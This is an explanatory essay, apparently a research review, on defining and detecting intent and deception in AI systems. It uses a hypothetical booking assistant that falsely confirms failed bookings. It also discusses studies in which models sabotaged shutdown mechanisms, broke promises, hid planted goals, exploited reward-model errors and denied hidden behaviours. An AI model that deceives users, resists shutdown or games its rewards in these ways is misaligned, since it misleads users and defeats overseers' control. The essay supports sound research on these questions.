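Lederman and Mahowald give three criteria for a good explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. It should predict accurately, cover many situations that one can specify in advance, and make its predictions easy to derive. An apple's "desire" to fall fails the second criterion because nobody can say beforehand when the apple will have it. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, might convince someone for an hour that it has a mind, but one can predict more of its behavior, including its blunders, by describing it as a table of stock responses. A wish for coffee does well on all three criteria. A friend can use it to predict roughly when a person will want a cup and when she will have had enough, which nobody could work out from atomic physics in time.

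An investigator could apply the same standard to the booking assistant by writing 100 new conversations in which a booking fails. In half, the user says she will go to a competitor if there is any problem, and in the other half she says she will try again on the same site. The simple description is that the assistant confirms every booking by reflex, while the intentional description is that it wants to keep the user and lies only when the truth would lose her.

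| What the assistant does | Correct predictions from the reflex | Correct predictions from the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms falsely in 49 of the first 50 and 47 of the second 50 | 96 | 52 |
| Confirms falsely in 46 of the first 50 and 5 of the second 50 | 51 | 91 |

In the first row, the aim predicts the replies little better than a coin toss, so saying that the assistant wants something serves no purpose. In the second, the aim predicts well enough to be worth attributing, although a sceptic can still explain the replies as a reflex by adding an exception for users who promise to try again. The investigator's next step is to test other subjects, perhaps by having users ask whether a rival sells the same seat for less or whether they can cancel free of charge. If the aim keeps predicting the replies and the sceptic needs a new exception each time, the list of exceptions soon becomes harder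 to use than the aim and doesn't help predict the next reply.

The investigator has to specify the aim before she reads the replies. Otherwise she can choose an aim to fit whatever the model said, just as someone could explain why a lectern stays still by saying it wants to. She should also repeat all the tests without the system prompt, and again with the assistant playing a different character, such as a consumer journalist. If the pattern disappears without the prompt, the aim belonged to the character the deployer wrote. If it persists across every character, the network they share is the more likely source.

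## Counterfactual definitions of intent for AI systems

Comparing how the booking assistant treats users who would leave with how it treats users who would stay tests a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if something were different. Several researchers have defined intent using counterfactuals. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants so that they will grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so their growth was her aim. The same reasoning applies to a machine that chooses between actions, without any claim about whether the machine is conscious.

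Carroll and colleagues require reasoning or planning about an objective in order to separate a systematic pattern of behaviour from an accident, such as a single false confirmation that a model sends at random during training. But they admit that researchers do not agree on what it means to understand a system as reasoning or planning. Formal definitions of intent replace this requirement with a calculation.

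### Guaranteeing a result

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the agent's own view of the world. The agent has a probability for each way things might stand, and a utility, a number that measures how good each outcome is for it. The expected utility of an action, EU(a), is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent intends an action *a* if it performs *a*, has at least one alternative, and

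EU(a) ≥ EU(b) for every alternative b.

The agent does what it expects to be at least as good as any alternative. Someone having an epileptic seizure does not intend it, because they could not have done otherwise.

An agent can intend an action without intending all of its results. To identify the intended results, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare *a* with a reference set of alternatives. The agent intends to affect a variable *O* if *O* belongs to some set of variables *S* such that, for some alternative *b* in the reference set,

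EU(a) ≤ EU(b, with S fixed at the values that a would give it)

and no smaller part of *S* satisfies the inequality. In words, if something else had already secured those results, the agent would have found *b* at least as good. *S* has to be as small as possible because otherwise we could add any side effect to a set that already passes and count it as intended.

Suppose the booking has failed, and the assistant can send either the false confirmation or an honest explanation. Its utility is the user's rating, which is 0.8 if she believes the flight is booked and 0.3 if she does not, so the false confirmation earns 0.8 and the explanation 0.3. But if she would believe the flight was booked whatever the assistant wrote, the honest explanation would also earn 0.8. The assistant therefore lies in order to affect her belief.

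Now suppose that users rate any short message 0.8 and any long one 0.3, whatever they believe, and that the honest explanation is long. Guaranteeing the false belief would still leave the honest explanation with a rating of 0.3, so the assistant does not intend that belief. It intends to be brief, and the false belief is a side effect. The table adds a mixed case, in which a rating starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.3 if the user believes the booking exists and by 0.2 if the message is short.

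| What users reward | False confirmation | Honest explanation | Honest, belief guaranteed | Honest, brevity guaranteed | Honest, both guaranteed | What the assistant intends to affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Belief |
| Brevity | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Brevity |
| Belief and brevity | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Both |

In the mixed case, the false confirmation is still the assistant's better option if only the belief or only the brevity is guaranteed. Someone who tested the two results separately would conclude that the assistant intended neither. The definition avoids this mistake because *S* can contain both variables.

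A surgeon who loses a patient in a dangerous operation intended to affect whether the patient survived, but did not intend the patient's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends a particular outcome only if it thinks the outcome is possible and expects no other possible outcome of that variable to be better. Ward and colleagues found a flaw in this rule. For a video recommender, the best possible outcome might be that the viewer falls asleep with the app running, which the recommender cannot bring about. Under the rule, the recommender intends people to watch only when they fall asleep, not when its choice of videos keeps them watching.

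Their 2024 definition drops the rule and applies to policies, which specify what an agent does in each situation. An agent that follows policy *p* intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set *S* such that, for some alternative policy *q*,

EU(p) ≤ EU(q, with S fixed, in certain situations, at the values that p would give it)

and no smaller set of outcomes or situations will do. In words, guaranteeing the outcome would leave the agent just as content with another policy. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause only what its own decision causes, as the agent sees the world. If a user would believe in her booking whatever the assistant wrote, perhaps because a friend had assured her of it, the assistant does not intentionally cause her belief.

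### Conditions from criminal law

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, takes a different route, because he expects algorithms that cause harm to reach the courts before legislatures have written rules for them. As Carroll and colleagues restate his most basic definition, a system intends a result through an action if four things are true:

- the system could have acted otherwise;
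- it can observe whether the result occurs;
- it foresees that the action will cause the result;
- the result benefits it.

The booking assistant therefore intends to deceive the user only if it could have replied differently, can tell from the conversation whether she believes it, expects "Your flight is booked" to convince her, and has something to gain if it does. When a short reply happens to mislead her, only the last condition is unmet.

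A definition of intent for machines has to fit several details that courts have worked out. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Otherwise, people could attempt unlikely killings without being punished. An English court also found that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means of exposing it. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result in both cases.

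Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition differs from the law on side effects. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money does not need the passengers to die, but knows they almost certainly will if the bomb goes off. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and in England it can be enough for murder. Ashton extends their definition to such cases in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021). The test is how likely the side effect is if the plan succeeds, so a bomber cannot excuse himself by pointing out that his bomb was unreliable.

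An assistant that sends false confirmations only because they are short therefore still intends the false belief obliquely if it foresees that users will almost certainly believe them, even though the belief adds nothing to its rating. Ashton thinks oblique intent is especially important for algorithms, which are more likely to cause harm while carelessly pursuing something else than to aim at harm. Oblique intent may also be easier to prove, because a court doesn't have to identify the algorithm's aim.

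### Deception in three parts

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, combine intent with belief to define deception. A structural causal game is a causal diagram like the one for the booking case, with a probability rule for each variable and with several agents that make decisions and receive utilities. One agent deceives another about a claim if:

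1. it intends to bring about the other agent's decision;
2. the other agent believes the claim, and the claim is false;
3. it does not believe the claim itself.

They also define belief by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false.

Their main example is a war game. A signaller, which is strong nine times out of ten, either defends or retreats. Its opponent sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its strength, which is retreating if it is weak. The opponent's best policy is to attack only signallers that retreat, so a weak signaller gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would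 retreat and get 3, so it defends in order to prevent an attack. The opponent then has a false belief, because it acts as though the signaller were strong and would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. The remaining condition also holds, since the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak and its behaviour therefore does not reflect a belief that it is strong.

In the booking case, the assistant deceives the user. Her decision is the rating she gives, which depends on whether she thinks she has a flight. If a high rating were certain, the assistant would do just as well by being honest, so it intends the rating. The user rates the conversation as she would if she had seen a successful booking, and she would have rated it lower if she had seen the error, so she falsely believes that her flight is booked. The assistant sends the same confirmation whether the tool reports success or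 failure, so it does not believe the claim.

If users reward only short messages, she would have given the same rating had she seen the error, so we cannot infer from it what she believes about the flight. We can infer a belief from her decision to stop looking for flights, but the assistant gains nothing from that decision and does not intend it. Whichever decision we use, the assistant's behaviour is not deception under the definition. It is also not deception if the assistant misreads the error code but would have reported a failure that it recognised, because that assistant believes what it says. Ward and colleagues give the similar example of a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99 percent of the time and makes an honest mistake.

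The earlier paper *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an *incentive* to deceive without using belief or intent. That definition covers an AI that misleads people as a side effect of seeking accurate predictions, and one that denies people information it does not have itself. It suits developers who want strong guarantees of honesty, but it is too broad for deciding who meant to mislead whom.

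### One test, three levels

All of these definitions apply to something that chooses. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to identify such things. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe would stay as it is if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. The paper's example of an agent is a mouse on ice that can go left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, going right finds it 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If someone reverses the odds, going right finds it only 30 percent of the time, and a mouse that knows this will go left.

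A thermostat does not adapt if an engineer turns its heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only in combination with the process that created it. They similarly count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. They generally do not count the finished policy as one, because its weights no longer change. In the booking case, the intent test can therefore give different answers for the developer, the training process and the released model.

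Suppose the developer collects ratings at the end of each chat because asking passengers after their flights would cost more. If users were going to hold the false belief anyway, the developer would still choose the cheaper method, so it does not intend the belief. Managers who do not know that the method produces false confirmations cannot intend them either. But suppose they know about the confirmations and chose the method only because the confirmations keep customers on the site. If users were going to hold the false belief anyway, an honest design would be equally attractive to the managers, so they do intend the belief.

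We can apply the test to the training process by repeating the training with simulated users who believe the booking exists whatever they read. False and honest replies then earn the same 0.8, so training no longer pushes the model towards lying. If the original model usually told the truth, the retrained one probably will too. Training was therefore responding to the false belief, so by a purely behavioural definition the process "intended" it. Ward and colleagues concede that such a definition can attribute intent to almost anything that adapts. As with the intentional stance, attributing intent adds little here.

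A released model can still respond to what it reads, so we could add a note to the system prompt saying that the website shows every customer a confirmation page, and that customers trust the page over anything the assistant writes. An assistant that lies to create the belief would then have no reason to lie, but one that confirms by reflex would send the same four words. If the assistant still sends them, the developer may have intended only to save money and the model may have intended nothing, although training selected the reply because it misled people.

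### Goals that nobody can read off

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's calculation requires the agent's utilities and its model of the world. Carroll and colleagues object that language models usually do not have these in a form that anyone can look up. Ashton hoped that machines would be easier to examine than defendants, because experts can open an algorithm, while jurors, as an English judge once reminded them, "cannot take the top of a man's head off". But Ashton admits that some algorithms that play games at superhuman level never explicitly predict the results of their actions.

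Ward and colleagues answered this objection in 2024 with a version of the test that needs no utilities. Let R(W) be how a system behaves in a world W. The system behaviourally intends the outcomes in a smallest possible set S if

R(W) ≠ R(W, with S fixed at the values that its behaviour in W gives it).

In words, the system changes what it does once the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this agrees with the utility version if two conditions hold: the system finds the best policy however its environment changes, and it departs from its alternative policy only for strictly higher utility. The second condition matters in the booking case because guaranteeing the belief gives lying and honesty equal utility. An assistant that kept lying out of indifference would not change its behavior, so its intent would go undetected.

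Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4. It told a user who feared a heart attack to call for medical help, but recommended aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was on its way. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get help.

In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive. They compare this to a man who wants to kill his uncle and accidentally runs over a pedestrian without realising that it is his uncle. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have recognised the instructions all along, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case it may have intended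 to instruct him. To interpret the test, an investigator has to know how the system understands the situation, which the behavioural version was partly supposed to make unnecessary.

### Which alternatives count

Changing the reference set can change what an agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the money either way.

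The booking case has the same weakness. When users reward only brevity, the assistant counts as intending to be brief if its only alternative to lying is a long explanation. If it could also write "The booking failed", which is just as short, neither brevity nor anything else in the ratings explains why it lied.

The problem of closeness arises again in choosing the diagram's variables, because that choice can change what a person counts as intending. In one version of the trolley problem, pulling a lever sends a runaway trolley into a man whose body stops it before it reaches five others. The person at the lever intends only the collision if the diagram has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, but she intends his death if a single variable covers both.

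Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model, but suggest principled choices for the reference set, such as doing nothing, doing what others expect or doing what is best for society. For deception, an honest policy is the natural comparison. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a reference policy already known to be safe. An investigator should name both the aim and the honest reply before testing.

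### Several goals, one behaviour

An assistant that lies when the truth would lose a customer may want to keep her on the site, get a high rating or avoid an angry reply. Any of these goals would lead it to tell the same lie, and to be honest if she were certain to believe in the booking whatever it said. Ward and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions.

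Further interventions can separate some of the goals. If the user says that she will stay but always gives a low rating when something goes wrong, an assistant whose only goal is to keep her can tell the truth, while one whose goal is a high rating will still lie. The game CoinRun provides a real example. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so nobody could tell whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end. Agents trained with coins in various places did pursue the coins.

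Each intervention rules out only the goals that predict different behaviour from what is observed in that situation. If two goals predict the same behaviour in every test anyone can run, investigators cannot tell them apart. This is harmless if the goals also lead to the same behaviour in every situation the assistant will meet, but an investigator can rarely be sure of that. For example, an assistant that aims to please users and one that aims to please whoever is checking the logs might behave differently only when nobody is checking.

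A reflex can also produce the same behavior as a plan. Sahbane and colleagues avoid this problem in two toy games by testing every possible setting, but they note that doing so may be infeasible in realistic problems. If the assistant's reply depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about the conversation, there are 1,048,576 combinations to test. The researchers suggest random sampling, but if a reflex and a plan differ in one combination in a thousand, 1,000 random tests have about a 37 percent chance of missing the difference.

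A reflex that matched a plan under every possible intervention would satisfy the behavioural definition, and Ward and colleagues could accept this. They cite Richens and Everitt's result that a system which adapts almost optimally to changes in its environment must encode an approximate causal model of it. Such a system is not much like a dog that whines at the door. But the result concerns adaptation to a wide range of changes, and passing 100 tests on bookings shows much less. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a more cautious method, which calculates an agency score and an "intention quotient" from a system's recorded behaviour. If the agency score is too low, or the quotient falls between two thresholds, the method generates counterfactual scenarios and averages the scores over them. The average may still be too ambiguous to support a conclusion.

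### Coins that deceive

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates the problem of judging from outputs with two coins. One determines whether a program announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it says that it will admit this. A quarter of the time the program announces that it will trade and hide it, although nothing in the program favours hiding anything. Shkolnikov lists four mistakes that researchers can make with language models:

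- treating a model's later report of a choice as proof that it had made the choice earlier;
- treating a randomly drawn reply as the one the model preferred;
- treating a preference for a false reply as a preference for misleading someone;
- treating misleading behaviour as proof that the model came up with the strategy itself.

To avoid mistaking error for deception, Shkolnikov varied what the recipient already knew. Two models played a trader who had used an insider tip and had to answer a manager's question about it. With the payoff held neutral, their preference for hiding the tip was 33 and 13 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know about it. This is close to the test of guaranteeing a belief, except that the guaranteed belief is true instead of false. In both tests, the reply can no longer change what the recipient thinks. The result is evidence that the chance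 to mislead affected the models' choices, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording. With negatively framed questions, the differences were only 8 points and 1 point.

Shkolnikov argues that even a perfect version of this test would not show whose objective the model was pursuing. Training and the prompt determine a model's responses, apart from random draws, so an objective supplied from outside can always explain them. He knows of no experiment that solves this problem. The argument is a strong objection to the claim that a model *originated* a deceptive aim. But his own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside, as long as the system intends to mislead the recipient in pursuing it.

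## Evidence that a model itself holds a deceptive goal

To show that the booking assistant itself intended to deceive, wherever the aim came from, a researcher would need evidence of three things. The assistant must represent the truth, meaning that something inside it registers that the booking failed. It must also represent what the user believes, or will believe after reading the reply. And it must write "Your flight is booked" because of the effect on that belief. An assistant that misread the error code doesn't meet the first condition. One that confirms every booking automatically may register the failure, but neither the failure nor the user's beliefs affect what it writes.

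Formal tests of intent assess these conditions from a model's behaviour. Researchers have also read models' written reasoning, measured activity inside their networks, and searched for goals planted in the models.

### Changing what the model is told

Smith and colleagues recommend putting a model into closely related situations, changing what it has reason to believe each time, and checking whether its actions change to match. Researchers used this approach to study sabotage that looked like self-preservation. Although the behaviour wasn't deception, they also had to infer a model's aim from its actions.

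Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on, sometimes even when the researchers had told it in advance to allow the shutdown.

An agent that wanted to survive might well behave like this. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, looked for a simpler explanation by reading the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment. They found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and that it often considered whether the shutdown message was part of a puzzle.

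Rajamanoharan and Nanda then changed the instructions. When the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. When the prompt asked the models to shut down only after finishing the task, they complied perfectly. A model with a strong wish to survive would have had a reason to resist in both versions. They do not rule out a weaker wish that instructions override, but they think this environment allows too many other explanations to reveal one.

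In Palisade's own tests, clearer wording reduced shutdown resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but did not end it. The strongest prompt in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* says that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) extends the work to more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and several of them, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted the shutdown. They were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user prompt, a difference that a wish to survive would not predict.

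Critics of Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied that the simpler explanation still attributes an aim to the model. A model that reasons "I cannot finish if I am switched off" has worked out that survival serves its task, and it could conclude the same about almost any task. Defenders answered that developers or users can limit a prompted aim by changing the prompt, and that an aim that persists across conversations is much more dangerous. They thought the experiment added almost no evidence for a general drive to survive, but one critic thought it showed exactly the reasoning that people had long worried about.

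The booking assistant could go wrong in the same way as Gemini. Suppose its system prompt says "complete the customer's booking before ending the chat", and it treats a confirmation message as the last step. An investigator could add to the prompt that reporting a failure also completes the job. If the false confirmations stop, the assistant was probably trying to finish its task rather than keep the customer. It may still have known that the confirmation was false.

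As a further control, Shkolnikov suggests comparing falsehoods that would benefit the model with falsehoods that would not. In his stock-trading example, a model that traded on an insider tip protects its gains by denying it, but a model that did not trade gains nothing by claiming that it did. An assistant that falsely confirms 40 of 100 failed bookings and falsely reports failure for 38 of 100 successful ones is simply unreliable. If it falsely reported failure for only 1 of the successful bookings, its errors would mostly be ones that please customers. That pattern would fit an aim of pleasing them, but it would also fit a habit of confirming, so the investigator would still have to vary what the customer is likely to do in response.

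### What models write before they act

A model's written reasoning seems to offer a direct view of all three conditions. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such reasoning to study broken promises, with nine models playing six simple games. In one game, each player catches up to five fish from a shared lake, and if the total exceeds three fish per player, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. The prompt included the public announcements of the model and the other players, and the model then chose its real action in private.

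The models broke their announced promises in 56.6 percent of scenarios on average. Another model, GPT-5.1, then read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and graded how aware the model seemed, in each case, that it was breaking its promise. The shares below combine all nine models.

| Grade | What the reasoning contains | Share of broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of the announcement | 49.6% |
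| 2 | The announcement, but no sign that the action departs from it | 4.3% |
| 3 | The change, in neutral words such as "reconsidering" | 29.8% |
| 4 | Explicit words such as "lie" or "break promise" | 4.7% |
| 5 | Strategy, such as noting that the choice is private | 11.5% |

More than half of the broken promises fell in the two lowest grades, and about 16 percent in the two highest. About 40 percent of the broken promises by Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached grade 4 or 5, compared with fewer than 3 percent of those by GPT-5-mini, which broke its promises more often. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models chose whatever had the highest payoff without reflecting on the promise.

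That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is not a very good test of deception. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models never made the promises they broke, and a person might also ignore a promise he hadn't made. Each model played alone against a written description of the others, so there was nobody to mislead. The prompt also told it to maximise its payout.

The grades may also understate awareness, because a model that registered the promise without writing about it would still get a low grade. OpenAI, among other providers, filters the reasoning it releases, and its two smaller models had the highest shares of grade 1, at more than 80 percent each. Training can also make a model stop mentioning a shortcut it still takes, as Google's accidental penalty showed.

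In other cases the text suggests more intent than the model can have had. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, caught five fish after an announcement that it would catch none, and explained, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". This earned the top grade for strategic awareness. But the researchers had written the announcement, so the model had no such plan at the time and made up the motive afterwards. A smaller Qwen model argued at length for keeping its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded action was to catch five. That was the most common action across five attempts, so the reasoning may have come from a different attempt.

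Smith and colleagues accept reasoning text as a good source of labels for current models, because a model that plainly writes that it means to mislead someone leaves little doubt about its intent. They think it is a poor long-term solution. If researchers label as deceptive only the cases in which the model wrote down its plan, a detector trained on those labels may learn to spot written plans and miss deception that the model doesn't write down.

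When Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025, models struggled to carry out complicated deception without spelling it out in their written reasoning, so the absence of a plan there was some evidence that the model didn't have one. This inference is getting weaker. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) notes that models can do more and more without written reasoning, and that several developers have accidentally put pressure on that reasoning during training.

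### Reading a model's activations

As a network processes text, it computes thousands of numbers at each step, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. The most basic kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The probe flags a text as, say, dishonest if its score passes a threshold. To find the probe's weights, researchers collect activations from replies they have already labelled honest or dishonest, and a training procedure picks the weights that best separate the two groups. The researchers then apply the probe to unlabelled replies.

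A probe could help most with the first condition. If it reliably finds that the assistant registers a failed booking while writing "Your flight is booked", the assistant did not misread the error code, but this would not show why it wrote the sentence. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2025 that researchers should aim to read a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or doubting that something is the case. He proposed "thought logging", a running record of these attitudes. Much work on the insides of networks finds only concepts. Finding "booking" and "failed" inside the assistant does not show whether it believes that the booking failed, fears that it might, or is merely processing the customer's question about failed bookings.

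Most work on probes therefore targets something narrower than deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false, and explicitly exclude deceptive intent. The booking lie is an easy case of what they call a contextual falsehood, because anyone who reads the conversation log can see that the error message contradicts it. A model that falsely denies having a hidden goal is much harder to catch, because another model could make the same denial truthfully.

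In 2025 researchers at Apollo Research reported that a linear probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found an error in the code that set the threshold for flagging a reply. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive replies.

### Lie detectors on models that were trained to lie

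Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute found a deeper problem in the models that researchers use for such tests. These are often *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. A model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. Training may instead have changed its belief or taught it the answer as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

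They therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. They wrote a prompt describing a secret behaviour, such as knowing that the user is female and denying it, and collected about 2,000 conversations in which a model followed the prompt. They then trained the model on those conversations with the prompt removed. The trained models discuss the secret in their reasoning but deny it in their replies.

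To check that the models had learned more than a memorised answer, the researchers tested some of them on tasks where the secret mattered only indirectly. In one, the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about visiting a bakery, which requires a choice between masculine and feminine forms. In 78 percent of cases on such tasks, the newer Qwen version assumed the gender it had learned. A model trained to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on an average of 94 percent of new problems. Neither result would be likely if the models had learned only to deny a secret when asked about it.

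The researchers then compared detectors on models prompted to lie and on models trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
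| Unrelated questions | The odds of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, another model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. That score overstates how useful the detector would be elsewhere, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies that showed up in the reasoning. They point out that the problem is partly circular, since researchers can label a reply as a lie only in a setting where they can already detect lies.

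The probes did not all fail for the same reason. When the researchers used the original prompts about the user's gender and did no training, the Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline. The other two probes did badly even without fine-tuning. The Apollo probe's poor score is partly due to its threshold. A randomly chosen lie scored higher than a randomly chosen honest reply about 75 percent of the time, so the probe could partly distinguish lies from honest replies, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

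Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that detectors will be one useful tool among several, and the strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope far out of reach for current methods.

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of the same kinds of model and an eighth that they trained themselves. They used 163,016 labelled conversations and larger probes that read several layers of the network and many words at once. They measured the chance that a probe scores a false denial of a hidden goal higher than an honest one. This was between 90.4 and 99.7 percent on five of the eight models, and 81 and 83 percent on two others, which concealed the user's gender.

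These figures are not directly comparable with Cooney and colleagues' balanced accuracy, because they do not depend on the choice of threshold. Part of the gain may also come from the question rather than the probe. When the researchers asked a model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying, the median score was 91.3 percent, while their large probe's median was 90.8 percent.

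The remaining model, trained to underperform at maths, scored only 63 percent. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and that the model did not believe it had a hidden goal in that conversation. Once the conversation included an example of its underperformance, the score rose to 93 percent. Their explanation is reasonable, and they support it with a second method of interpreting activations. But researchers have to be careful with such arguments, because a probe can never be shown to be wrong if every miss counts as proof that the model had no belief to detect.

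The model that the researchers trained themselves steers business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and denies doing so, but it behaves normally for users on the free tier. The probe caught 94 percent of its false denials to business customers and wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest replies. When a free user asked the same question, the probe flagged 2 percent of the denials. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. An investigator who interviewed only that persona would wrongly conclude that the model has no such goal.

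*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) gives another reason for caution about personas. Its test material includes falsehoods that models produced while playing characters with false beliefs about the world. Probes often failed on these falsehoods, and the probes also responded to concepts that were merely correlated with lying in their training examples.

Even a good detector can mislead an investigator if lies are rare. Suppose one denial in 100 is a lie, and a probe catches 94 percent of the lies but wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest denials. In 10,000 denials, it flags 94 lies and 198 honest denials, so only about a third of the flagged denials are lies.

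A probe's success also doesn't show whose aim the falsehood serves. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions, on which such models often repeat the government's position. On all but the smallest model, every probe separated the false answers from the true ones at least 98 percent of the time. So the models appear to register the official line as false while repeating it. But the aim of misleading the public could belong entirely to the people who decided how to train them.

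### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score replies during training. For example, it learned from invented documents that these programs overrated recipes containing chocolate, and it began to add chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams of auditors then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using the model's training data, its behaviour and the features active inside its network. The fourth, which did not find it, could only converse with the model and had no access to its training data or weights.

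The model with the planted objective also exploited reward-model errors that it had only read about and had never been rewarded for exploiting. A model that aims to please reward models would have reason to do this, but one that had learned only specific habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would not. This is good evidence that the model represents a goal. The case also shows that investigators can find such a goal, at least if they have access that normally only a developer has.

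AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of exercise repeatable. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not admit to when asked, and an AI agent audits them. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that access to a model's internals did not make the agent a better auditor.

In these audits the researchers know that there is something to find, a great advantage over someone investigating an ordinary product. They also know who put it there, so Shkolnikov's objection about origins applies to AuditBench too. Smith and colleagues warn that fine-tuning normally shapes what a model does, so a planted "goal" may be a set of habits. Researchers have to check a fine-tuned model for beliefs and aims much as they would any other model.

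### Why certain examples are scarce

Every detector needs examples of deception that researchers are sure about, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not have enough. An apparent lie may be a reflex rather than a plan, as with the model that wrote harsher summaries for loan applicants of certain nationalities. They also cite role play and changes in a model's beliefs as problems.

Researchers often get a well-behaved model to lie by putting it in a story. In one prompt from an honesty test called MASK, the model is a secret service agent who must answer the president's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the documents were safe, but it also described itself snapping to attention and fixing its eyes on the president, so it seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write such prompts,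 it most often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. A model that thinks it is writing a scene may not be trying to deceive anybody, just as a novelist isn't when a villain in the book lies to the police.

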